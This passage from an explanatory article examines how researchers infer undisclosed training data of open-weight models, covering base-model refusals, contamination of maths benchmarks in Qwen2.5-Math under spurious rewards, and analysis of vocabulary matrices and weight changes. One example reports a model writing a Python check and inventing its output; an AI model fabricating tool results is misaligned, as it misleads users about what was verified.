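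Safety filtering can have a similar effect without adding any refusals. Google's report on Gemma 2 mentions "considerable safety filtering of our pre-training data". Suppose that 100 passages contain a harmful request, and the other person helps in 60, refuses in 20 and does something else in 20. If a filter removes 50 of the passages with help, 50 passages remain, and the share of refusals rises from 20% to 40%. A model that learns these frequencies will refuse more often.

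People also refuse each other in ordinary text, or write that they can't help or don't know how. When a prompt labels the next speaker "Assistant", the base model predicts a plausible reply, and a refusal is often plausible. This fits the incompetent refusals of LLaMA 1. Finally, models differ in capability. LLaMA 1 sometimes just repeated the instruction, and Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that this weakness, rather than the absence of ChatGPT text, might explain why its refusals look different.

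Each explanation leads to a different prediction:

| Explanation | What should follow if it is right | What a test needs |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot transcripts in web text | Removing them lowers refusal | The corpus, and retraining without the transcripts |
| Instruction or synthetic data in pretraining | Refusal rises once the developer adds this data | Checkpoints from before and after, and the data |
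| Safety filtering | The same corpus without the filter gives less refusal | The unfiltered corpus, and retraining |
| Ordinary refusals between people | Models trained only on older text also refuse | A corpus with reliable dates |
| Capability | Larger models trained on the same data refuse differently | A series of model sizes with one corpus |

Final weights include none of this material. A researcher can measure how often Gemma 2 refuses and in what words, but a reply that begins "As an AI" could come from web transcripts or from instruction data. Even the half-chat Gemma that called itself ChatGPT is at most evidence that the corpus contains text about ChatGPT. It doesn't link that text to refusal.

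Comparing releases from different developers doesn't solve the problem either. LLaMA 1 and Gemma 2 differ in general ability and in the date, filtering and mixture of their training data. Their chat versions also have different histories. Vicuna was made outside Meta, so its poor match with LLaMA 1 might partly reflect how it was trained. The study had only one pre-ChatGPT model among three, so it could suggest an explanation but not isolate it.

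### Evidence from models with open data

A reader of the post suspected that the supposed base models had received some safety training before release, and suggested testing Pythia, whose training data is public. Kissane and colleagues then found that Pythia 12B refused 13% of harmful requests, although it often produced nonsense. When they put Vicuna's opening text back into the prompt, Pythia refused every harmful request, often by claiming incompetence. The weights were the same in both tests, so a base model's refusal rate depends on the prompt as well as the model.

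Pythia's training corpus, the Pile, contains almost no ChatGPT transcripts. *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026), a study of where models' statements about themselves come from, found no instance of "as an AI language model" in the Pile's 383 billion tokens. Pythia's refusals must therefore have another source, most likely the ordinary refusals in the human writing that makes up most of the Pile. But Pythia is a weak model and its measured refusal rate is only 13%, and the keyword count may include sentences that begin with "I cannot" but aren't refusals.

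Šekrst also tested whether transcripts that do reach the corpus change a base model's default behaviour. Dolma, the corpus from which Ai2 drew OLMo 2's pretraining data, contains the same phrase 0.28 times per billion tokens, or roughly 730 times in 2.6 trillion. The supervised fine-tuning data contains it about 2,664 times per billion. Šekrst prompted 32 checkpoints of the OLMo 2 1B base model with "As an AI language model, I don't have" and measured the probability of "feelings" as the next word. It stayed near zero across four trillion tokens of pretraining, ending at 0.0013, and rose to 0.246 after supervised fine-tuning.

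This is good evidence that a few transcripts in a large corpus didn't teach the model a chatbot's stock phrases. It's weaker evidence about refusal, because the phrase concerns feelings rather than harmful requests, and a larger model might learn more from rare text. The base model had also learned to portray a chatbot when a prompt called for one. Of its first-person statements as an AI, 74% were responses to prompts that began a story about a chatbot. A prompt with an "Assistant" label may also bring out a chatbot character.

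*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) compares OLMo checkpoints on 60 harmful requests. The base model rarely refuses, while the checkpoint after supervised fine-tuning and all later ones refuse nearly every request. A direction that controls refusal appears by the end of supervised fine-tuning and changes little afterwards. The common assumption that refusal first appears in post-training is therefore close to right for this family, though the base model might refuse more with a different prompt, as Pythia did.

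Results are more mixed for Olmo 3, whose base version had already seen instruction data in midtraining. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) supplied the first few tokens of the 7B base model's reply and let it write the rest. When the reply began with "I'm sorry", the model refused harmful and harmless requests alike. When it began with words typical of worked reasoning, the model refused more selectively, much like Ai2's post-trained versions. They link these behaviours to different types of training data, but have shown only a correlation.

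Wang and colleagues did test cause and effect for reasoning, and their method could be applied to refusal. In Olmo 3's midtraining data, 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces begin with "Okay". The researchers replaced the word with "chicken" throughout a 10-billion-token version of this data and retrained the model from the same checkpoint, with the same recipe, data order and random seed. Any difference between the two models therefore came from the data. They then made each model begin its answers to 500 mathematics problems with "Chicken". The model trained on the original data solved 2.4% of the problems, and the one trained on the edited data solved 37.2%.

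Starting with "Okay" still helped the model trained on the edited data, even though that data no longer contained the word. It had already improved accuracy before midtraining, so the association also had an earlier source. The same could be true of refusal. If someone removed every refusal from Olmo 3's midtraining data and the base model still refused, the cause might be the earlier web text.

Other researchers have trained models from scratch on data altered to make them safer. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, filtered harmful content from web text, rewrote some of the text to explain the dangers, and turned harmful passages into dialogues in which an assistant refuses and explains why. In many dialogues they replaced the labels "User" and "Assistant" with personal names or occupations, so that refusal would not depend on the chat format. In safety tests, the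 share of attacks that drew harmful output from the model fell from 38.8% to 8.4%. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) adds passages of reflection on safety to the pretraining text and tests the base models before any fine-tuning. The rate of harmful completions was 9.89% without these passages and 2.92% or 1.01% with them, depending on the version.

So pretraining data can make a base model safer without any post-training. Neither result shows which kind of text made Gemma or Qwen refuse, and Maini and colleagues combined filtering with written refusals, so their overall figure doesn't separate the two effects. Models trained only on historical text would better test whether base models learn to refuse from ordinary refusals between people. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) lists several that researchers can download, including a 13-billion-parameter base model whose training text ends in 1930.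 If such a model declines harmful requests, chatbot text and modern safety filtering can't be the cause, unless newer text slipped into its corpus.

### What the word "base" covers

Researchers often use base models as a clean starting point. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), a study of how models learn to refuse too much, focuses on them because developers do not disclose how they post-trained their instruction-tuned versions. Starting from a base model lets the experimenters control the fine-tuning, but the pretraining data is also unknown. *MLLMEraser* (2025) presents refusals by the base version of Qwen2-VL, a model that also processes images, as occurring without any "specialized alignment". Qwen2's pretraining included instruction data, so the base label is weak support for that claim.

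Pretraining and post-training increasingly overlap. In a talk published by AI Engineer (2026), Varun Singh, who leads pretraining at Arcee AI, describes developers moving material like that used in supervised fine-tuning into earlier stages of training. He mentions an exception, MAI-Thinking-1, whose developers excluded synthetic data and filtered other models' output from their web text. Outsiders can't rule out other models' output in the training data of most recent base models, according to *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), which compares an older OpenAI base model to the uncontaminated steel made before the first nuclear tests.

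A released base model may therefore already have been trained on assistant-style examples. If it refuses, a researcher can say that the behaviour was present before the developer's post-training, but not that it arose from ordinary web text or without any training to refuse. Instruction data in pretraining also affects comparisons between the base and post-trained versions, because it shapes both. A comparison such as the Gemma crosscoder can therefore label a latent "shared" even though assistant-style examples created it.

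Developers can reduce the ambiguity by releasing an earlier checkpoint, as Arcee AI did for its 400-billion-parameter model Trinity Large. The normal base version comes from the end of pretraining, after 17 trillion tokens. "TrueBase" comes from the same run after 10 trillion tokens, before Arcee added any instruction data. If researchers gave both versions the same harmful requests and only the later one refused, the change would have happened during the last seven trillion tokens. Instruction data would be an obvious candidate for the cause, but Arcee also lowered the learning rate (the size of the training steps) during this period, and the two checkpoints alone can't separate these effects. TrueBase may also have learned from chatbot transcripts in its web text, since Arcee's description excludes only instruction data.

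## Qwen2.5 and memorised mathematics benchmarks

In 2024 Alibaba released the weights of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a seven-billion-parameter base model for mathematics. It became a popular starting point for reinforcement learning research because it improves quickly and reaches high scores. In 2025 researchers began to disagree about why it improves. The main question was whether the model had already seen the test problems, which nobody outside Alibaba could look up.

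Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained the model with RLVR using either correct rewards or useless ones, and measured the effect on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 mathematics problems. Correct rewards raised the score by 29.1 percentage points. Random rewards raised it by 21.4 points, rewards for matching a wrong answer by 24.1, and rewards for answer format alone by 13.8. The same useless rewards often did not raise the scores of Llama 3 or OLMo 2.

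Their explanation starts with GRPO, the training algorithm they used. For each question, the model writes a group of answers. Each answer receives an advantage A, which is positive if its reward is above the group's average and negative if it is below. For each token, r is its probability under the current weights divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. Leaving aside a term that keeps the model close to its starting point, GRPO adjusts the weights to increase:

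min(r · A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

The clip function keeps r between two limits, for example 0.8 and 1.2 if ε is 0.2, so that a single batch of answers cannot change the model too much.

With random rewards, A is positive about as often as it is negative, so upward and downward pushes on a token's probability cancel out on average while the ratio of its current probability to its original one stays between 0.8 and 1.2. Above 1.2, clipping removes the upward pushes and leaves the downward ones, and below 0.8 it does the opposite, so on average training pulls the token back toward its original probability. But a token that started above about 0.83 can never reach the upper limit, because 1.2 times its original probability is more than 1. On average, training can push such a token up but never down. Random rewards therefore make the model more likely to write what it was already almost certain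 to write.

Shao and colleagues identify one such habit in Qwen2.5-Math, code reasoning, in which the model writes Python-like code as part of its solution although it can't run it. During training with spurious rewards, the share of answers with code reasoning rose from 65% to over 90%. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* points out that this share rose together with the MATH-500 score. On this account, random rewards teach the model nothing new and only make it use a helpful habit more often.

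### Completing a problem from its first words

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that random rewards instead strengthen remembered solutions. Some GitHub repositories contain benchmark problems with their official solutions, and a developer who collects web text on a large scale will probably collect these too. Such contamination is hard to remove completely, and outsiders can't easily detect it without the corpus.

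Wu and colleagues therefore tested directly for memorisation. They cut each problem off after 40%, 60% or 80% of its text and had the model continue it, always taking the most probable next token. Then they checked whether the continuation exactly matched the rest of the problem and whether the model went on to give the correct answer.

One MATH-500 problem begins "Suppose a and b are different prime numbers greater than". Given only these words, Qwen2.5-Math-7B added "2" and then asked for the number of whole-number divisors of a(2a + b) − 2a² + ab, which is how the real problem continues. Nothing in the opening words suggests this expression, so the model had almost certainly seen the problem in training. It then simplified the expression to 2ab, the product of three different primes, and correctly counted 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 divisors, since a divisor can include or leave out each prime. It also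 wrote a Python program to check this and made up the program's output, also 8.

This answer contains both a remembered problem and code reasoning, so the two explanations don't exclude each other. The test also can't rule out that the model solved the problem itself, because it remembered the question but its working is valid.

The results for the 60% cut were:

| Benchmark | Number of problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B: exact completion | Llama 3.1 8B: exact completion | Qwen2.5-Math-7B: correct answer |
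|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 3.8% | 53.6% |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2% | 0% | 43.4% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 0% | 13.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MinervaMath | 272 | 0.4% | 0% | 2.9% |
| LiveMathBench | 100 | 0% | 0% | 2.0% |

The AMC and AIME are American mathematics competitions. The 2024 and 2025 AIME make a useful comparison because Alibaba released Qwen2.5-Math between them. The model completed six of the 30 problems from 2024 and none from 2025. The May 2025 version of LiveMathBench is also newer than the model. Dates alone could explain this pattern if the model memorised problems that were online before its release.

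Llama 3.1 8B is a good control for the completions but a poor one for the answers. Under the same settings, it solved only 1.6% of the MATH-500 problems when given the full text, so little can be inferred about its memory from its low score on incomplete ones. The instruction-tuned Llama solved 43.6% of the full problems and correctly answered 15% of those cut at 60%. Some of those correct answers may be lucky guesses, since the scoring checks only the final number, so exact completion is stronger evidence of memorisation.

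The newer Qwen3 models show similar signs of memorisation, but only clearly in their base versions. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen3-14B-Base completed 43.6% of the problems exactly, while the post-trained Qwen3-14B completed 7.4%. Both presumably saw the same pretraining text, so post-training seems to hide the memorisation without removing its source. If a developer releases only post-trained weights, a low completion rate is therefore weak evidence that the benchmark was absent from the training data. The same doubt applies to models built on Qwen weights, such as the DeepSeek-R1 distilled models that start from Qwen2.5-Math.

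### Chat format and fresh arithmetic

Part of the gain from spurious rewards may come from the prompt format rather than from memory or code. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model, solved 72.2% of MATH-500 problems without Qwen's official chat format and 50.6% with it. Training that starts with the chat format therefore starts from an artificially low score. The 21.6-point difference is almost exactly the gain that Shao and colleagues got from random rewards, and Wu and colleagues found that the apparent gains largely brought the model back to its score without the format.

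*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up to *Spurious Rewards* by the same team, similarly reports that a "spurious prompt" improved the same model's MATH-500 result by 19.4% over Qwen's default prompt. A researcher who reports gains from reinforcement learning on this model should therefore first look for the best prompt for the version without that training.

Wu and colleagues interpret the return to the earlier score as a sign of memory recall. The scores alone don't establish this, because an unfamiliar format could also disrupt problem-solving that doesn't rely on recall. On LiveMathBench the format made little difference (7 of 100 problems solved without it and 5 with it), but scores that low left little room for a larger drop.

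To test reinforcement learning on problems that the model can't have seen, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates random arithmetic. Their dataset, RandomCalculation, combines whole numbers from 0 to 100, and fractions, squares and cubes made from them, in expressions with 1 to 20 steps. One five-step problem is:

18² / (34/8) + 89/4 − (49/9) · (56/4) + 62²

The answer is about 3866.263. Models rarely get all the decimals right, so a reward of 1 for an exact answer and 0 for anything else would almost always be 0. Wu and colleagues used a graded reward instead, where a is the model's answer, b is the correct one and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero:

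reward = 1 − 0.5 · min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 · min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1)

For example, if the correct answer is 100 and the model outputs 100.5, it loses 0.25 for the absolute error and 0.0025 for the relative error, and receives about 0.75.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems and tested it on 300 others, in separate runs with five-step and ten-step problems. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and beat the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. With random rewards or rewards for wrong answers, training was unstable, and the gains were small on five-step problems and faded on ten-step ones. With inverted rewards, which favour wrong answers over right ones, performance collapsed. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct also needed correct rewards to improve, but it never beat the best of 16 attempts by its untrained version.

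Wu and colleagues conclude that these results rule out Qwen's mathematical ability as the reason for the spurious gains and point to contamination. The experiment does show that random rewards don't help this model with every kind of mathematics. But besides being newer than MATH-500, RandomCalculation consists of long decimal calculations, and writing code that never runs is unlikely to help with those. If random rewards only made code reasoning more frequent, as Shao and colleagues believe, they could raise MATH-500 scores and leave RandomCalculation unchanged without any contamination. The graded reward also differs from the one in the original experiments. New word problems in the style of MATH-500 would better distinguish these explanations.

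Wu and colleagues also measured the overlap between the model's answers before and after training with random rewards, on a scale from 0 to 1, and found 0.60 on MATH-500 and 0.25 on ten-step arithmetic. They take this as a sign that the model had already memorised the MATH-500 solutions. They also use the clipping argument to explain the difference. On MATH-500 the numbers in the answers typically start with high probabilities, which random rewards can only raise, while on ten-step arithmetic a typical probability is about 0.5. As with the previous comparison, familiar types of problem could produce the same difference even if the model had not seen these particular problems.

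Both sides therefore agree that clipping in GRPO amplifies what the model was already likely to write, but they disagree about whether the amplified text reflects a problem-solving method or a memorised solution. The answer depends on the pretraining data.

### An account of the memory in layers 18 to 20

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, accept contamination as the cause and look for where in the network the remembered solutions come from. They compare Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which has 28 layers, with a version trained on spurious rewards. Most of their tests contrast questions the model got wrong before this training and right afterwards, which they treat as leaked, with questions it got right both times, which they treat as stable.

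They first measured perplexity, which shows how unpredictable a model finds a text. For an answer of T tokens after a question X, it is:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) · Σ log P(token | X and the earlier tokens))

Perplexity is 2 if the model gives every token a probability of 0.5, and 10 if it gives every token 0.1. During 150 steps of training with incorrect rewards, Qwen's perplexity on the correct MATH-500 answers fell, but its perplexity on the full text, including the question, rose. Yan and colleagues call this the Perplexity Paradox. They attribute it to the model learning a shortcut from the question to a stored answer, which weakens its general grasp of language. Both perplexities rose in Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, so rising full-text perplexity is a common side effect of this training, and only the falling answer perplexity sets Qwen apart. On LiveMathBench, Qwen's answer perplexity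 stayed high.

To find the layers involved, Yan and colleagues used what they call path patching. Their main test was activation patching, in which they copied activations from the trained model into the base model one layer at a time and measured how much of the higher accuracy returned. They tested attention and the MLP separately. The MLP is the part of each layer that processes each token on its own, and many researchers regard it as the main store of facts. Copying MLP activations restored more accuracy than copying attention activations. Recovery was high from the early layers through layer 20 and dropped sharply at layer 21. From this and other tests, they conclude that layers 18 to 20, which they call the Functional Anchor, trigger the retrieval of a stored answer. The patching result alone doesn't single out these three layers, because recovery was also high in earlier layers.

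They call the layers from 21 on Structural Adapters, which reshape the activations to fit the retrieved answer. The evidence comes from replacing parts of each MLP's weights with average values and measuring how much the model's predictions change. For two of the three weight matrices, the effect was largest at layers 21 and 22. This shows that these layers matter for the output, but it doesn't by itself show that training changed them most.

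The logit lens shows which token a model would choose if it stopped at a middle layer. It takes the activation after that layer and applies the model's final step, which normally turns the last layer's activation into probabilities for the next token. Yan and colleagues sampled two answers to one MATH-500 question, a correct one ("4") and a wrong one ("3"). In the correct run, a first signal appeared at layer 19, and the MLP at layer 23 then strongly promoted "4". In the wrong run, the MLPs at layers 23 to 25 still promoted "4", but the signal at layer 19 was weaker and the model answered "3". Two more questions showed the same sequence. In Llama and OLMo, the answer appeared only in the last few layers.

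### Interventions on the trained model

These observations don't show that the layers cause the gains, so Yan and colleagues also swapped weights between the two models. The table gives the accuracy on the questions they had labelled as leaked:

| Model | MATH-500 | MinervaMath |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 78% | 50% |
| Model trained with spurious rewards | 98% | 88% |
| Trained model, MLPs of layers 18–20 reset to base | 86% | 72% |
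| Trained model, MLPs of layers 21–22 reset to base | 92% | 78% |
| Base weights except in layers 18–20 | not given | 42% |
| Base weights except in layers 21–22 | 80% | 32% |
| Base weights except in layers 18–22 | not given | 46% |

Resetting layers 18 to 20 removed 12 of the 20 points that training had added on MATH-500, and 16 of 38 on MinervaMath. The same resets barely affected the stable questions. This is good evidence that changes in these layers contribute to the gains. But keeping only the trained versions of layers 18 to 22 gave a lower MinervaMath score than the base model's, so most of what is needed for the gain must lie elsewhere or depend on several parts of the network at once. Yan and colleagues describe the shortcut as partly distributed.

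The first row of the table is more troubling because a question counts as leaked only if the base model got it wrong, yet here the base model answers 78% of the leaked MATH-500 questions correctly. The two measurements presumably differ in the prompt or in how the researchers sampled the answers. If so, the base model could already solve many of these questions under other conditions, and the gain on them might come from a better format or from chance.

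Yan and colleagues then picked ten neurons in each layer, multiplied their activity by a factor and measured the change in accuracy. At layer 18, weakening the neurons lowered accuracy on the leaked datasets by 3.8 points and strengthening them raised it by 4.4, while accuracy on LiveMathBench showed no clear pattern. However, the formula for choosing the neurons gives extra weight to those that promote the tokens of the correct answer, so strengthening them could raise accuracy whether the model recalls the answer or calculates it.

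A more selective version uses a probe at layer 19 to estimate whether a question is leaked, and weakens the neurons only if the estimate is high. The probe flagged 79 of the 128 MATH-500 questions that the model had newly learned to answer, and the model then got 19 of the 128 wrong. The probe flagged no questions from AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench, so the intervention doesn't affect the model's answers on these benchmarks of new problems. The method is useful for auditing suspicious gains, but it doesn't show that most of them depend on the shortcut, because the model still answered 109 of the 128 questions correctly.

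Llama and OLMo support the account less than they seem to. Training with spurious rewards didn't improve them much, so there was little gain for patching to restore and no reason to expect a special layer. A better control would be a model that does improve with spurious rewards and whose training data is known to be clean. Qwen3-8B shows contamination in the partial-prompt test and has a logit-lens pattern like that of Qwen2.5-Math, but its path-patching results resemble those of Llama and OLMo. Yan and colleagues attribute these mixed results to weaker contamination, but their account may also fit Qwen2.5-Math better than its successor.

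### MinervaMath and the missing corpus

The biggest problem is how Yan and colleagues decide that a benchmark is contaminated. Besides MATH-500, they chose MinervaMath because it showed the other large change under spurious rewards. But when Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each of the 272 MinervaMath problems, it completed only one exactly. Given 80% of the text, it completed 2.9%, compared with 2.2% for Llama. By that measure, MinervaMath looks as clean as LiveMathBench.

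This result has two possible explanations. One is that the model learned the MinervaMath answers without memorising the wording of the questions. The corpus might contain translations, paraphrases, or solutions without their questions, or the model may have seen a problem too rarely to reproduce it word for word. The partial-prompt test would miss all of these cases, so it can show that a model has seen a text but can't prove that it hasn't. The other explanation is that MinervaMath is uncontaminated and spurious rewards also help on problems the model doesn't remember. The gains there would then support Shao and colleagues, and the layers that Yan and colleagues found would have more to do with how the model solves or formats problems than with memory. Treating a large gain from spurious rewards as a sign of contamination assumes that the first explanation is correct.

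The published replies haven't settled whether contamination explains the gains from spurious rewards. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen et al., 2025) argues that spurious rewards can help even without contamination. It treats its training data as clean because none of its datasets are among the sources Alibaba lists for Qwen2.5-Math. This is weak evidence, since the list doesn't show what else was in the web text. The revised *Spurious Rewards* abstract of February 2026 still attributes the gains to the clipping bias and code reasoning and doesn't mention contamination. It adds that the gains from random rewards on Qwen "do not reflect genuine capability improvements", which Wu and colleagues would also accept. The *Spurious Rewards* summary for ICML 2026 recommends testing new methods on several model families and routinely including random rewards as a control. The Qwen team appears not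 to have published a reply.

With the released weights, a researcher can show that resetting the MLPs of layers 18 to 20 lowers accuracy on certain questions. To say that these layers retrieve memorised solutions, she would also have to know that the model was trained on those solutions, and nobody outside Alibaba knows this for MinervaMath. The same uncertainty affects claims that reinforcement learning strengthened a "reasoning circuit" in Qwen, if the evidence comes from a benchmark such as MATH-500. With a fully open model, researchers could test the memorisation claim directly. They could train two copies that differ only in whether the corpus includes MinervaMath, apply the same spurious rewards to both, and check whether the pattern in the middle layers appears only in the copy trained on the problems.

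## What weights and technical reports reveal about undisclosed data

Outsiders can't look up whether Alibaba trained Qwen2.5-Math on MinervaMath, but they can look for indirect evidence. Training changes the weights in ways that depend on the data, models sometimes repeat text they were trained on, and developers describe some of their data in technical reports. Such evidence often shows that the training data included a certain kind of text. It seldom shows that a text was absent or how much of the data it made up, and claims about where a mechanism came from usually depend on knowing one of these.

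### Reading the vocabulary matrices

A model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. The embedding matrix holds a vector for each token, used when the token appears in the input. The output matrix also holds a vector for each token, used to score it as a candidate for the next token. The score is the dot product of that vector with the last layer's activation. Some models use one matrix for both purposes. Training adjusts these vectors, so they may contain information about the training text.

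Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, analysed the output matrices of Gemma 2 2B, Qwen2.5 1.5B and gpt-oss-120b with singular value decomposition:

W = U S Vᵀ

W is the output matrix, with one row per token. The decomposition breaks it into separate directions, and S gives the size of each. Each column of U scores every token on one direction. Miyashita read the 20 highest-scoring tokens for each of the 30 largest directions. Finding these tokens takes five lines of code and doesn't require running the model.

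The most tightly clustered direction in Gemma consists of words in pre-nineteenth-century spelling with the long s (ſ), such as "itſelf". The average cosine similarity among its top 20 tokens is 0.88. Miyashita infers that Google trained Gemma on a large amount of digitised historical text. The direction is almost identical in the base and chat versions, so post-training didn't create it. In Qwen, the tightest clusters consist of Korean script. Some looser clusters contain vocabulary that Miyashita considers too objectionable to print, so readers would have to repeat the analysis to check that finding.

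The historical spellings could also be tokens that the model hardly ever read. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, point out that at every training step the model learns to lower the scores of tokens that are not the next one. Tokens that never occur in the training text only ever have their scores lowered, so their output vectors drift in a common direction and may form a tight cluster. Miyashita argues that clusters among the largest directions point to frequent text, but doesn't test this on a model whose training data is public.

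Land and Bartolo did run such a test on their method for finding neglected tokens. In OLMo 7B, the length of a token's embedding vector and their other indicators closely tracked how often the token appeared in the training data, over ten orders of magnitude. The vectors therefore carry information about frequency, at least in a model trained the way OLMo was. Land and Bartolo then prompted the model to repeat each token in the most suspicious 2% of the vocabulary, which found 175 of the 191 tokens that the model could hardly produce.

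### Lottery phrases in gpt-oss

*What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, measured the length of every embedding vector in OpenAI's open-weight model. About 936 tokens, mostly reserved tokens and bytes that never occur in valid text, had very short vectors. The post concluded that these tokens probably never appeared in training. Weight decay, which shrinks weights slightly at each step, would then have shortened their vectors.

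The non-English tokens with the longest vectors included Chinese phrases from gambling and adult websites. The author asked gpt-oss and GPT-5 models, which share most of their vocabulary, to translate 50 such tokens. A model receives each token as a single unit, without its characters, so it can translate the phrase only if it learned the token's meaning in training. The models recognised some of the phrases and consistently failed on others.

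A correct translation is good evidence that the phrase was in the training data, but it doesn't show where the phrase came from. Recognised phrases tended to have more search hits on GitHub (a rank correlation of 0.448). GitHub hosts both spam and lists of phrases for moderators to block, so a model could have learned the name of an adult website without reading a page from that site. A failed translation is much weaker evidence that a phrase was absent, because the model may have read it too rarely to learn its meaning.

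The vector lengths are also hard to interpret. A commenter on the post objected that they reflect several factors at once and that the argument from weight decay assumes particular training settings. For gpt-oss, Miyashita found Chinese lottery phrases among the weakest tokens in the output matrix, while the post reported similar phrases among the longest vectors in the embedding matrix. Someone who used only one matrix could conclude that these phrases were rare or that they were common, depending on the matrix.

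### What a tokenizer records

Most developers build a model's vocabulary by byte-pair encoding, which starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens into a new one. The order of the merges therefore shows which pairs were common in the text used to build the vocabulary, which may differ from the model's training data. *Can Released LLM Vocabularies Support Token-Level Estimation of Hidden Corpora?* (2026) describes a method by Hayase and colleagues that compares this order with samples of candidate text, such as different languages or code, to estimate the share of each.

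This is one of the few methods that yield proportions, but they are coarse. The survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) also notes that they describe the data used to train the tokenizer. Developers often reuse tokenizers, so this data can differ from the model's training data. OpenAI built the gpt-oss tokenizer by extending GPT-4o's, so the lottery tokens were in the vocabulary before gpt-oss training began. The first OLMo models use a tokenizer that another group had trained on the Pile, the corpus behind Pythia, so applying the method to OLMo would estimate the composition of the Pile. The mismatch is visible in the weights, since Land and Bartolo confirmed 178 neglected tokens in OLMo 7B and only 14 in a Pythia model of similar size.

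### How far post-training moved the weights

When a developer publishes both versions of a model, researchers can measure how much the weights changed between them. Zhaohui Wang (2026), in *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, did this for eight pairs, using two measures for each weight matrix and averaging them over each layer:

cosine similarity = (W_base · W_chat) / (‖W_base‖ · ‖W_chat‖)

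relative change = ‖W_base − W_chat‖ / ‖W_base‖

A relative change of 0.01 means that the difference is 1% as large as the original weights. Post-training altered almost every matrix, but only slightly. The cosine similarity was above 0.99 in all eight pairs. This measure barely registers small changes, since even a relative change of 0.1 lowers it only to about 0.995. The relative change separates the models better:

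| Model | Mean relative change |
|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.006 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.011 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.015 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.045 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.045 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.049 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.110 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.156 |

Wang associates the small change in Mistral with post-training that was mostly supervised fine-tuning, and the large one in Llama 3.2 with heavier reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the model for answers people prefer. The weights don't confirm this, because a short round of supervised fine-tuning with large steps can move them further than a long round of RLHF with small ones. Model size seems to matter too, because the smallest Qwen2.5 changed three to four times as much as the larger two. Wang acknowledges that differences in architecture and data confound these comparisons.

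These numbers are somewhat uncertain, because an appendix to the same study gives 0.016 for Mistral, 0.007 for Qwen2.5 3B and 0.122 for Llama 3.2 1B, which reverses the order of the first two. The large gap between Mistral and Llama 3.2 remains.

Much larger changes are easier to interpret. Alibaba made the Coder and Math versions of Qwen2.5 by continuing to pretrain the general base model on specialised text. Their cosine similarity to that model is only about 0.53 to 0.75, far below that of any post-trained version. A researcher who found a similar value between a supposed base model and its chat version would have good reason to suspect long additional pretraining. The value wouldn't show what text the developer used, so it would give no evidence about MinervaMath.

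Low weight similarity also doesn't always mean different behaviour. Wang shuffled the order of the neurons in one MLP of Qwen2.5 1.5B and adjusted the connections to match, so the MLP computed exactly the same function. The cosine similarity between that MLP's weights and the corresponding weights in the instruction-tuned version fell from about 1 to 0.002.

### Estimating proportions from the change in weights

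The direction in which fine-tuning moved the weights reveals more about the training data than the distance does. Each training example pushes the weights a certain way, so examples that push the base model toward the fine-tuned one resemble the data that produced the change. In *WARP*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) use this idea to estimate the proportions of each kind of data in a fine-tuning mixture. To test it, they fine-tuned BERT and GPT-2, two small older models, on known mixtures of, for example, four kinds of news article.

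The best version of the method missed each category's true share by an average of 4.6 percentage points for BERT and 10.4 for GPT-2, where assuming equal shares missed by 15.4. The researchers knew all the possible categories in advance and had labelled samples of each from the same source as the training data. Someone studying Llama 3.2 would have neither the full list nor such samples, and if they left out a category, the method would divide its share among the others.

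*Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models* (2026) describes another approach, which trains a second network to predict the proportions of a model's training data directly from its weights. It works on models with 90,000 to 150,000 parameters, trained on mixtures of Shakespeare, children's stories and Wikipedia. The second network needs many example models with known mixtures, and training thousands of models the size of Llama would cost too much.

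### Substitutes for the hidden data

Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, try to find texts that could have turned a base model into its fine-tuned version. Their method selects a set of documents from a public pool whose combined effect in training would move the base model's weights toward those of the fine-tuned model. They tested it by training a new model on the selected texts and comparing its accuracy with that of a model trained on the real data.

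In the main test, the original model sorted news articles into four topics. The researchers chose 1,000 of 10,000 Wikipedia passages, none of which came from the real training set, and used the fine-tuned model to label them. Training on randomly chosen passages gave 65.6% accuracy, the selected passages gave 80.1%, and the real data gave 88.3%. The method worked less well for film reviews, where random passages gave 55.2%, selected passages 63.8%, and the real data 80.9%.

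Finding a dataset that reproduces the change in weights doesn't show that the developer trained on it, so it doesn't establish where a mechanism came from. Different datasets push the weights in similar directions, which is why Wikipedia passages can stand in for news articles. Morris and colleagues write that the texts they find "may or may not be the exact training data". Their method also requires the base weights, so it doesn't work on gpt-oss and other models released only in post-trained form.

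### Training examples that models repeat

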